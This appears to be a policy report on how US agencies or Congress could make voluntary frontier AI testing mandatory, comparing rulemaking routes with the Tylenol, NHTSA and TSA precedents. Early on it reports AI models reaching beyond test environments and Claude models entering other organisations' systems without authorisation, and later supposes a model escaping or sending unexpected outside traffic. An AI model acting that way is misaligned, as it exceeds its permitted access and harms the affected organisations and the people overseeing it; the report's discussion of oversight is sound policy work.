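# From voluntary to mandatory AI testing: administrative action after an incident compared with legislation

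## Voluntary AI testing and the two ways to make it binding

In government AI testing, public officials or people working for them examine highly capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon, often before the developer releases the model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for this work. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the testing. Developers can refuse testing by either body, and as of December 2026 no US federal law makes refusal an offence.

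That arrangement came under strain in mid-2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By December, Microsoft, which has its own agreement with CAISI, was arguing in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that the government should test the most advanced models before release and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law".

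An agency can make voluntary AI testing binding by using a power the legislature has already given it, or the legislature can pass a new law. The usual view is that agencies act faster than legislatures but produce less durable results. Readers need some legal terms before checking that view against real cases.

### From guidance to statute

The government might want a developer to hand over a new model 30 days before release so that officials can test how well it hacks. This demand can take five legal forms.

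The weakest option is guidance. NIST could publish a document that recommends the 30-day handover and describes a sound test. A developer that ignored the document would break no law, though it might later have to explain its decision to a court or a customer.

A voluntary agreement goes further, because the developer and the agency settle who sees the model, on whose computers, and under what secrecy rules. Nobody can force a company to sign, but some promises, such as confidentiality, may bind both sides once they have signed. A voluntary framework offers testing or safety terms to a whole industry, and any company may decline them without breaking the law.

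An agency order is compulsory and usually names who must comply. In June 2026, for instance, the US government used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A regulation is also compulsory, but it applies to every company that fits a description, including companies founded later. US agencies ordinarily adopt regulations through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, considers the public's responses and then issues the final rule.

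Orders and regulations are administrative acts, and both need an enabling statute, the law that gives the agency its power. This is the weak point of the administrative route, because a court can strike down the 30-day handover requirement if no statute authorizes it, however alarming the incident that prompted it.

Within constitutional limits, Congress can create the duty, choose the agency, set the fine and provide the money in a single statute. Several bills now before it would require some form of testing. But Congress often writes only the outline and leaves the agency to fill in the rest by regulation, which adds an administrative stage with its own delays.

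Executive orders are none of these five things, but they confuse many readers because they look like law. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes them as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch. A president can therefore tell the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a hacking test, but cannot tell OpenAI to take it unless a statute already confers that power. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad one on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

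### The five parts of a testing duty

"Developers must have their models tested" is not yet a duty that anyone could enforce. A workable text has to answer five questions:

1. Which models does it cover? The line could follow computing power, measured ability, the size of the company or an official's decision.
2. When does the duty begin? Training, first use inside the company, release to selected partners and release to the public are all candidates, and months can separate them.
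3. What test do officials run, and who designs it?
4. What follows from a bad result? The developer might have to fix the model, delay it, restrict its users or merely report the finding.
5. What penalty applies for refusing?

Whether a company cooperates with testing is separate from how its model performs, since a company can cooperate fully with a model that does badly or refuse to submit one that is harmless. A law could fine every refusal and still allow any model to be sold, whatever its score.

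### How the US scheme developed

In July 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to test their models for biological, cyber and other risks through internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), but no such federal regulations followed.

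The first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for openness about the tests or their results and did not include the other frontier developers.

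CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

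Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework with developers. The benchmarking process would measure the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*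 (2026).

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This gives developers limited protection. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law, so an agency whose statute already allows it to impose such a requirement can still do so. A developer also could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer alone, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

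In the law firm article *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) thought the order's framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Another law firm article, Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, called the order a bigger step than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. That is an overstatement, because Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results, which is more than anything in the 2026 order.

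The agencies finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The order did not require them to publish it. Outsiders therefore know what the president asked for, but not what the agencies and developers agreed on.

Two more documents came out on 29 September. The first, an executive order, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term keeps the old term's legal definition for now, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The order does not require testing, but a new definition in statute could eventually change what is covered by any law that relies on the old one.

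The second document matters more here. Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which some press reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies undertook to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
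- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called this a vague reference that keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Trump called the pact "morally binding". According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), he justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are some evidence against this.

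Opinion on the pact was divided. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with other questions still open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called it a start. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that within days Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Creating this group does not by itself give anyone new power over a developer.

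### What the scheme settles and what it leaves open

After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models the order covers, based only on their cyber ability. The threshold is not public. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI might still examine it under an agreement. CAISI's agreements are with individual companies, and the list of those companies differs from the list of Joint Commitment signatories. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Joint Commitment, while Meta signed it but is not among the companies in NIST's May announcement.

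The order's thirty-day access period is a maximum, so a developer that gave access for two days would still be within the order's terms. The period also counts back from the developer's planned release to partners, which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. This gap is serious because the summer's incidents arose during developers' own evaluations, which a period tied to release can easily miss. The order also does not address retesting a model after the developer has changed it.

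The president ordered a classified cyber benchmark, and CAISI has its own working methods, but there is no published test procedure or pass mark. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work of benchmarking and with what resources, since the order came with no new money. The external auditors in the Joint Commitment judge whether a company's controls work rather than measure what the model can do.

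The voluntary arrangements specify almost nothing about what happens after a bad result. A high score on the benchmark makes a model "covered", and the developer may then offer access and discuss partners with the government, but no official gains the power to delay a release. NIST describes the CAISI agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", and under the Joint Commitment the company's own board sees to repairs.

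Companies face no penalty for refusing to take part, because neither the Joint Commitment nor the order has an enforcement mechanism. Some lawyers still doubt that companies can refuse without consequences. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage may bring participation close to "de facto mandatory". The export-control order against Anthropic must have added to that worry. If companies begin to hold models back until officials are satisfied, the result is de facto licensing, in which they wait for an approval that no law requires. Such pressure can work quickly, but it has no fixed limits or appeal procedure, and it lasts only as long as an administration chooses to apply it.

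### Four intervals for comparing cases

An agency or a legislature that wanted to make testing compulsory would have to answer all five questions in a binding text. How long that takes depends on where one starts and stops the clock, and a single figure can mislead badly. An emergency order issued within three weeks looks impressive until one learns that companies had a year to comply, or that a court annulled it in the meantime. Four intervals keep these things apart:

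1. Incident to binding text. This runs from the event, or from its disclosure if it stayed secret for a while, to the day an authority issues something that companies must obey. Pledges, guidance and draft rules do not stop the clock.
2. Binding text to required compliance. This ends on the day the duty in question falls due. Where a text has staged deadlines, the one that counts for AI is the deadline for the test itself, since naming a contact person or filing a plan can come much earlier.
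3. Temporary measure to permanent rule. Emergency acts often come with a promise of a proper regulation or statute, and this interval shows whether and when somebody kept it.
4. Time until expiry or annulment. This runs from the day of issue until the measure lapses, its author withdraws it or a court strikes it down. For a measure still in force, it is the measure's age so far.

For compulsory AI testing in the United States, the first interval has not ended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents by 6 August 2026. The Joint Commitment followed in under eight weeks, but it is not legally binding, so it does not end the interval. Four months after those disclosures, no federal authority had issued a text requiring developers to submit models for testing.

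## Administrative procedures that can bind companies within days or months

A US agency that started on an AI testing rule in August 2026 and followed the ordinary procedure would probably still be drafting its proposal four months later, in December. Agencies can act faster with instruments that skip public comment, bind only a few named companies, or last only a few months.

### How an ordinary rule gets made

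The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lays down the basic steps, and later statutes and executive orders have added others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) sets out a sequence that works roughly like this:

1. The agency chooses a problem, checks that an enabling statute covers it and collects evidence.
2. It drafts a proposed rule. If the economic effects would be large, it also estimates costs and benefits and submits the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the president.
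3. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority.
4. Companies and other members of the public send comments, often over 60 days for a big rule.
5. The agency considers the comments, changes the text where it sees fit and publishes the final rule.
6. It sends the rule to Congress, which can reject it by joint resolution, and waits for it to take effect. The wait is at least 30 days, or 60 for a "major" rule, which usually means one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

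The waiting periods in steps 4 and 6 total about four months for a major rule, but agencies do not always follow them. GAO (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025 had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day wait.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to develop and issue each of its standards from 1981 to 2010, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Individual standards took between 15 months and 19 years. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a strict standard of judicial review.

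Shifting priorities can delay a rule for years. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported that Revae Moran, the GAO director responsible for workforce issues, said OSHA would sometimes begin a set of regulations and then put it aside for years. She cited the standard for construction scaffolds, which took 19 years. The rules on construction cranes took nearly a decade, and in the meantime several cranes toppled and killed people.

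Even a series of disasters may not speed up rulemaking. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee in 2012, OSHA still had no rule to prevent combustible dust explosions nearly six years after federal accident investigators recommended one. Two years after the recommendation, an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers, and three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant.

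OSHA is unusually slow, so its average is a poor forecast for an AI agency. It took 50 per cent longer to issue standards than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two to five times as long as some other regulators, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. That would put the EPA's average at a little over five years and the fastest regulator's at under two. But OSHA's average covers only the standards it finished, and some still pending in 2012 had already taken longer than any of the finished ones.

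A finished rule can also give companies years to comply, and the agency can extend the deadline. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a rule requiring major carmakers to include automatic emergency braking on new cars by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which current systems had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. An AI testing rule could face similar pressure for a delay if developers found that their models could not pass.

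### The faster instruments

Five instruments can bind a company sooner. They differ in what the agency has to establish first, and in how many companies they reach.

| Instrument | What the agency must find | Whom it binds | How soon | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a named company | Whatever the enabling statute demands, such as a defect or a security threat | The companies named | On delivery, or on a date in the order | Until its end date or withdrawal |
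| Demand for information | Usually only that the information bears on the agency's duties | The companies that receive it | Days or weeks | One reply, or a fixed reporting period |
| Emergency temporary standard (OSHA) | Workers face grave danger and need the standard for protection | Every employer within its scope | On publication | Until a permanent standard, due within six months |
| Interim final rule | Good cause, or another legal ground for skipping prior comment | Everyone who fits the description | Usually on publication | No automatic end |
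| Final rule under the good-cause exception | Prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Everyone who fits the description | On publication, if the agency also waives the usual delay | Until repeal, amendment or annulment |

Notice and comment applies to rules, so an agency can issue an order to a particular company without it. The Transportation Security Administration used such orders to bind pipeline operators within weeks of the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack. The disadvantage is that an order covers only the companies it names. This would matter less in frontier AI than in workplace safety, where OSHA would have to name millions of employers. An agency could serve orders on all the leading AI developers in an afternoon, though it would have to update the list as new ones appeared.

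A demand for information is often an order too, but it only requires the company to provide information to the agency. Such demands face a particular obstacle in the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, before collecting certain information from the public. Ordinary approval involves two public comment periods, of 60 and 30 days. An emergency procedure is also available, and it took NHTSA one day in 2021.

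Section 6(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets OSHA issue an emergency temporary standard that takes effect on publication. The same text serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA is supposed to adopt within six months. OSHA takes more than seven years on average to develop a standard, so that deadline is hard to meet. This may be one reason it had not used the power for many years when *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* appeared in Occupational Health & Safety (2012). OSHA used the power again in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to issue a rule on vaccination and testing in large workplaces, but the Supreme Court blocked the rule two months after publication. The power covers dangers to workers, so for AI it is mainly a model of how a legislature might write an emergency power with a deadline.

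Interim final rules usually rely on the good-cause exception, which lets an agency skip prior comment. An interim final rule binds at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards, typically promising to answer the significant ones in a later final rule. An agency with good cause can also issue an ordinary final rule without making that promise.

Interim rules are final agency actions, and companies can challenge them in court immediately, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. Companies therefore cannot delay their response just because a rule is called "interim".

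### What counts as good cause

An agency that relies on good cause must publish its finding in the rule, with a brief statement of reasons. In practice agencies use "impracticable" when a deadline leaves too little time, "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies and threats to safety, and "unnecessary" for technical corrections or rules where comments could not change anything. They often cite more than one.

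An AI incident would most naturally fall under the public-interest ground. The argument dates back at least to the Attorney General's manual on the Administrative Procedure Act, which appeared soon after the Act itself and used immediate safety as an example of good cause. The Congressional Research Service (2016) advises that skipping comment is most often justified when delay would threaten public health or welfare, and only if the agency has documented the threat in its administrative record, the file of evidence behind the rule. An agency that had read about a model's escape in the newspapers, and had no logs or test results of its own, would have little evidence to put in that record.

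The law on the Act's good-cause exception is also not fully settled. GAO's 1998 report *Federal Rulemaking* concluded from the Act's legislative history and court cases that agencies should use the exception narrowly. Courts have since disagreed about how closely to review an agency's finding and which facts justify it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. They have also disagreed about whether the same test applies to skipping the comment period and to skipping the 30-day delay before a rule takes effect. For a major rule, an agency needs a further good-cause finding to avoid the 60-day wait. A careful agency would give its reasons for skipping each step.

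An agency can also take comments after it issues a rule and then replace the rule with a new final one. Courts are then less likely to annul the rule for lack of prior comment. For AI testing, this suggests issuing an interim final rule rather than a final rule with no further process. The agency could act just as quickly and would have a better chance of keeping the rule.

### How often agencies skip public comment

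Agencies often issue rules without seeking comment first. They published no proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules between 2003 and 2010, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). Among the rules in GAO's sample that had no proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77 per cent of major rules and 61 per cent of others.

The 2026 review covers January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies published 1,177 major rules in that period, and GAO identified 128, or about 11 per cent, that had been issued without a proposal. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier 35 per cent, because the newer review counted only interim final rules (116) and direct final rules (12). A direct final rule deals with something uncontroversial, and the agency withdraws it if anyone sends an adverse comment.

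Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71 per cent. They said prior comment would be contrary to the public interest in 75 of those 82, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13, often citing more than one ground. Agencies also relied on other exceptions to prior comment, citing another statute for 53 of the 116 rules and the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military and foreign affairs for three. An agency might also try that exemption for AI models with military uses.

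The fast route would be harder for an AI regulator than these figures suggest. More than half of the 128 rules date from 2020 and 2021, when agencies were responding to the pandemic. Thirty of them set terms for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses, and few businesses would sue to stop a loan programme. An AI testing rule would impose costs and delays on companies with large legal budgets. Outside the pandemic years, the federal government issued only two to ten of these rules a year. GAO did not judge whether agencies had used the exception properly, so its counts show only how often they claimed good cause.

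Agencies issued no later final rule for 64 of the 116 interim rules (55 per cent). They had asked for comments on all but one of the 116, and when they did issue a final rule, they nearly always recorded that they had considered the comments. In the earlier period, an agency that had defined a "pre-existing condition" under the Affordable Care Act received 4,627 comments and had published no response by the time GAO reported, according to Government Executive's *Agencies could communicate better during rule-making, GAO says* (2013). A company may therefore be bound permanently by an interim rule that the agency wrote in a hurry.

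Agencies can also use the good-cause exception to repeal rules. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed them to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment where the exception allows it.

### The Tylenol packaging rule

On 30 September 1982, news broke that people in the Chicago area had died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. Seven people died in all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had no national standard for packaging that would show signs of tampering.

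Two weeks after the first deaths, the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether to require tamper-resistant packaging. The drug industry asked for federal action, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). It needed to win back customers, and it also had good reason to prefer a federal rule to local ones. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, recorded that Cook County, which includes Chicago, had acted on its own in early October and that the FDA wanted one national rule to override local ones.

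The FDA went straight to a final rule, which it published on 5 November 1982 (FDA, *Control and Accountability of Labeling Associated with Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, 1983), 36 days after the first reports. The rule covered nearly all non-prescription medicines. The exceptions were skin products, toothpastes, insulin and throat lozenges (FDA, *Tamper-Resistant Packaging Requirements for Certain Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products*, 1992).

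The FDA took only five weeks, but it had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It already regulated how companies made and packed medicines. Some manufacturers already used tamper-resistant packaging, so nobody had to invent the remedy, whereas an AI regulator would have no existing public test to impose. The companies that would have to pay for the packaging rule also wanted one. The AI developers' Joint Commitment does not go as far as asking for a rule.

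The FDA's later work on the same rule shows how much time the emergency procedure had saved. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), published on 18 January 1994, proposed a modest amendment requiring companies to seal two-piece hard gelatin capsules. The agency, the industry and the type of product were the same as in 1982, but this time there was no emergency and the agency used notice and comment. It published the final version, FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), on 4 November 1998, nearly five years after the proposal.

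Congress took just over a year to pass its own law. According to the U.S. Congress' record of the *Federal Anti-Tampering Act* (1983), the House and Senate each passed a bill on 9 May 1983 and agreed on a common text at the end of September. The Act became law on 13 October.

The FDA acted 11 months before Congress, but its regulation covered how manufacturers packaged medicines, while Congress made it a federal offence to tamper with consumer products. *Statement on Signing the Federal Anti-Tampering Act* (Reagan, 1983) explained that the Justice Department had found that federal jurisdiction over tampering cases was questionable and that existing law allowed only misdemeanour penalties. The FDA could not have fixed either problem by regulation. An AI agency with the power to require tests but not to punish refusal would likewise need Congress to create the penalties.

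### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

For several years NHTSA relied on developers of self-driving cars to disclose safety information voluntarily. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed this on 29 June 2021 by requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully engaged.

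NHTSA could issue the order without a new law or regulation because the vehicle safety statute already allowed it to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". It did not have to find a defect in any car first, because the reports were meant to help it discover defects. NHTSA justified the order by citing the rapid evolution of the technology and the testing of new features on public roads. No single accident prompted it, so the time from incident to binding text cannot be measured.

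The order bound the companies on an attached list as soon as NHTSA served it on them. They had to report any qualifying crash they learned of ten or more days after service. They had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they reported less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly. The duty was to last three years. A company that failed to respond fully and truthfully risked a civil penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

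NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget for emergency paperwork approval on the day it issued the order. It received a six-month approval the next day, as NHTSA (2021) reported when it sought an extension. Companies therefore went from voluntary disclosure to facing daily fines in under two weeks.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only moved reporting to a new website and form (*First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2021). The second, which took effect on 15 May 2023, addressed some of the industry's concerns and wrote down practices NHTSA already followed, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). It also introduced a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system counts as "engaged".

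NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 under a new administration, made more substantial changes. It extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Minor collisions involving automated driving systems became reportable only if they met further conditions, such as expected damage of more than $1,000. Carmakers no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised as a step in the wrong direction. But the amendment also extended the reporting duty for three years from April 2025, when it was issued, and the maximum daily penalty had by then risen to $27,874.

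The order has therefore survived a change of president in a reduced form, unlike the AI reporting duty in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. One likely reason is that the NHTSA order rests on a statute and had become part of the agency's routine. The reports had informed numerous investigations, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and most commenters in spring 2026 supported an extension. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged, with 106 companies on the list. It estimated that they would spend about 19,200 hours a year on compliance, down from about 31,300 under the earlier version.

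The paperwork approval has been less stable than the order itself. The budget office approved the collection for three years in March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA described its application as an extension of a current approval, but by late May it was asking to reinstate a previous one, so the approval had apparently lapsed in between. A lapse matters because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody has to answer a federal collection of information that lacks a valid control number.

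NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a regulation. By May 2026, almost five years after the original order, it had not published a proposal.

### What a demand for information can and cannot do

NHTSA's experience helps explain why regulators often begin by requesting information. Many enabling statutes allow an agency to ask questions, and the agency usually does not have to prove first that anything is wrong. It does not need a technical standard either. The company often has the answers already, so responding takes little time. NHTSA estimated about two hours for each crash report. The replies can also supply the documented evidence that an agency needs later for an emergency rule.

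The agency still has to decide what companies must report, which was easier for cars than it would be for AI. NHTSA wanted an objective definition so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements, and it could use easily recognised events such as a death, an inflated airbag or a trip to hospital. AI incidents have few such markers. If a model under test sends unexpected traffic to an outside server, its developer might call this an attempted break-in, a configuration error or nothing worth mentioning. An order that left this choice to developers would produce very uneven reports.

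A reporting order also gives an agency only the information it requests. NHTSA's order does not collect the total distance each company's vehicles travel, so readers cannot tell from the reports alone which company has the lowest crash rate. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to add mileage, and others wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined both requests. It said that new pre-sale design standards, including third-party checks, fell outside the scope of an incident-reporting framework.

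An agency with a similar power over AI could require developers to report incidents, describe their safeguards and hand over the results of tests they had already run. It would be much harder to argue that a power to demand "reports or answers" lets the agency take a model and test it. Officials would also need a separate power to delay a release because of the answers, just as NHTSA has to use its powers over defects and recalls when a crash report reveals a dangerous car.

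Compulsory performance tests for self-driving cars are still at an early stage. The Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned regulations, includes an NHTSA rulemaking on "behavioral competencies" that automated driving systems would have to demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would first ask the public and the industry for comments and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA finishes by the end of that term in January 2029, the tests will become law about seven and a half years after the agency first required companies to report their crashes.

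## Pipeline cybersecurity after the 2021 Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening air passengers, is also responsible for the security of US oil and gas pipelines. For almost two decades it relied on voluntary pipeline guidelines. It imposed binding cybersecurity requirements within three weeks of the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, but a permanent regulation was still unfinished five years later.

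### Two decades of guidelines

Congress created TSA in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and gave it broad power to issue security regulations for transport. A 2007 statute required a review of the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and inspections of their most critical facilities. It also authorised binding pipeline regulations, with penalties for companies that broke them. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), the proposal for a permanent rule, acknowledges that until then the agency had never thought it necessary to use this regulatory power.

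TSA's pipeline security guidelines were voluntary. The Department of Transportation issued the first set in 2002, and TSA revised them with the industry in 2010 and 2011 and again in 2018. The 2018 edition added Section 7, which recommended ways to identify and protect computer systems and plan for attacks. TSA also checked companies against the guidelines, and by 2024 it had completed about 260 reviews of companies and 800 of individual facilities. But Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that TSA did not track how many companies had adopted the guidelines, and that critics thought the voluntary approach was unenforceable and uneven.

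GAO, one of the critics, made 15 recommendations about TSA's pipeline work in 2018 and 2019. TSA had carried out 12 of them by June 2021, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021), but the remaining three were important. The risk assessment TSA used to decide which pipelines to review first left out cybersecurity risks, and its plan for responding to pipeline incidents dated from 2010. Pipelines also received few resources compared with aviation (Parfomak and Jaikaran, *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, 2021).

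Well before 2021, TSA had both the legal power to regulate pipeline cybersecurity and warnings of the danger, and it seems to have lacked only the will to act. In 2012 a government response team identified a series of intrusions at US natural gas pipeline operators and linked them to a single campaign. In 2019 the Director of National Intelligence warned that a cyberattack could shut a pipeline down for days or weeks.

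### The attack and the first directive

The attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company took place on 7 May 2021, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024), which includes TSA. A criminal group called DarkSide infected Colonial's business computers with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company disconnected those computers from the systems that run the pipeline in case the infection spread, and this precaution stopped the flow of fuel. Colonial announced the shutdown on 8 May. It closed 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week and caused petrol shortages along the East Coast.

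TSA issued its first security directive on 27 May, and it took effect just after midnight. TSA's *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) applied only to companies that TSA had told that their pipeline or facility was critical. Those companies had to do three things:

- give TSA the name of a cybersecurity coordinator within seven days, and make sure officials could reach that person at any hour;
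- report cybersecurity incidents within 12 hours of identifying them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the AI testing body CAISI;
- compare their practices with Section 7 of the voluntary guidelines, identify any gaps, choose measures and a timetable for closing them, and report all this within 30 days.

The third duty required companies to compare their practices with the recommendations in Section 7 of the old guidelines, report any gaps, and explain how and when they would close them. A company that had never followed a recommendation was not in breach for that reason alone, but it would be if it failed to report and explain the gap. TSA supplied a standard form for the answers.

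This saved time because TSA did not have to write a new standard or decide which recommendations suited every pipeline. Within a month, it would also have comparable information about all the critical operators. An AI agency with the necessary power could do something similar by ordering developers to compare their testing with a NIST publication and report the differences.

GAO found that the guidelines used to assess companies left out key strategies for limiting attacks, and TSA officials agreed that the guidelines needed an update. A company could therefore meet Section 7 in full and still be badly protected.

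TSA's reporting duty was much broader than NHTSA's crash-reporting order. It covered events that might affect a computer system, including those whose cause the company was still investigating. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee using a shared login against company policy. A similar definition for AI would stop a developer from keeping quiet about strange behaviour until it had settled on an innocent explanation. It would also produce many trivial reports, and TSA narrowed its own definition a year later.

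### The emergency power and the oversight board

TSA could act this quickly because its statute gives it an emergency power. If the head of the agency decides that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security", TSA issues it without notice, public comment or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security, and without the cost-benefit analysis that executive orders would otherwise require. TSA did not need to rely on the good-cause exception to the usual rulemaking steps, because Congress had already decided what kind of emergency would justify skipping them.

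In return, the statute makes an emergency directive lapse after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board consists of the heads of several departments, including Defense, Justice and the Treasury, or their designees, along with the Director of National Intelligence and a representative of the National Security Council. It ratified the first directive on 3 July 2021 (DHS, *Ratification of Security Directive*, 2021), 37 days after TSA issued it.

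TSA also wrote an expiry date into the directive itself, separate from the 90-day limit. It was 28 May 2022, one year after the directive took effect. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, in *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, expected that ratification would give the directive indefinite effect. In practice, TSA has kept the annual expiry dates and reissued its directives, and each new version has gone back to the board.

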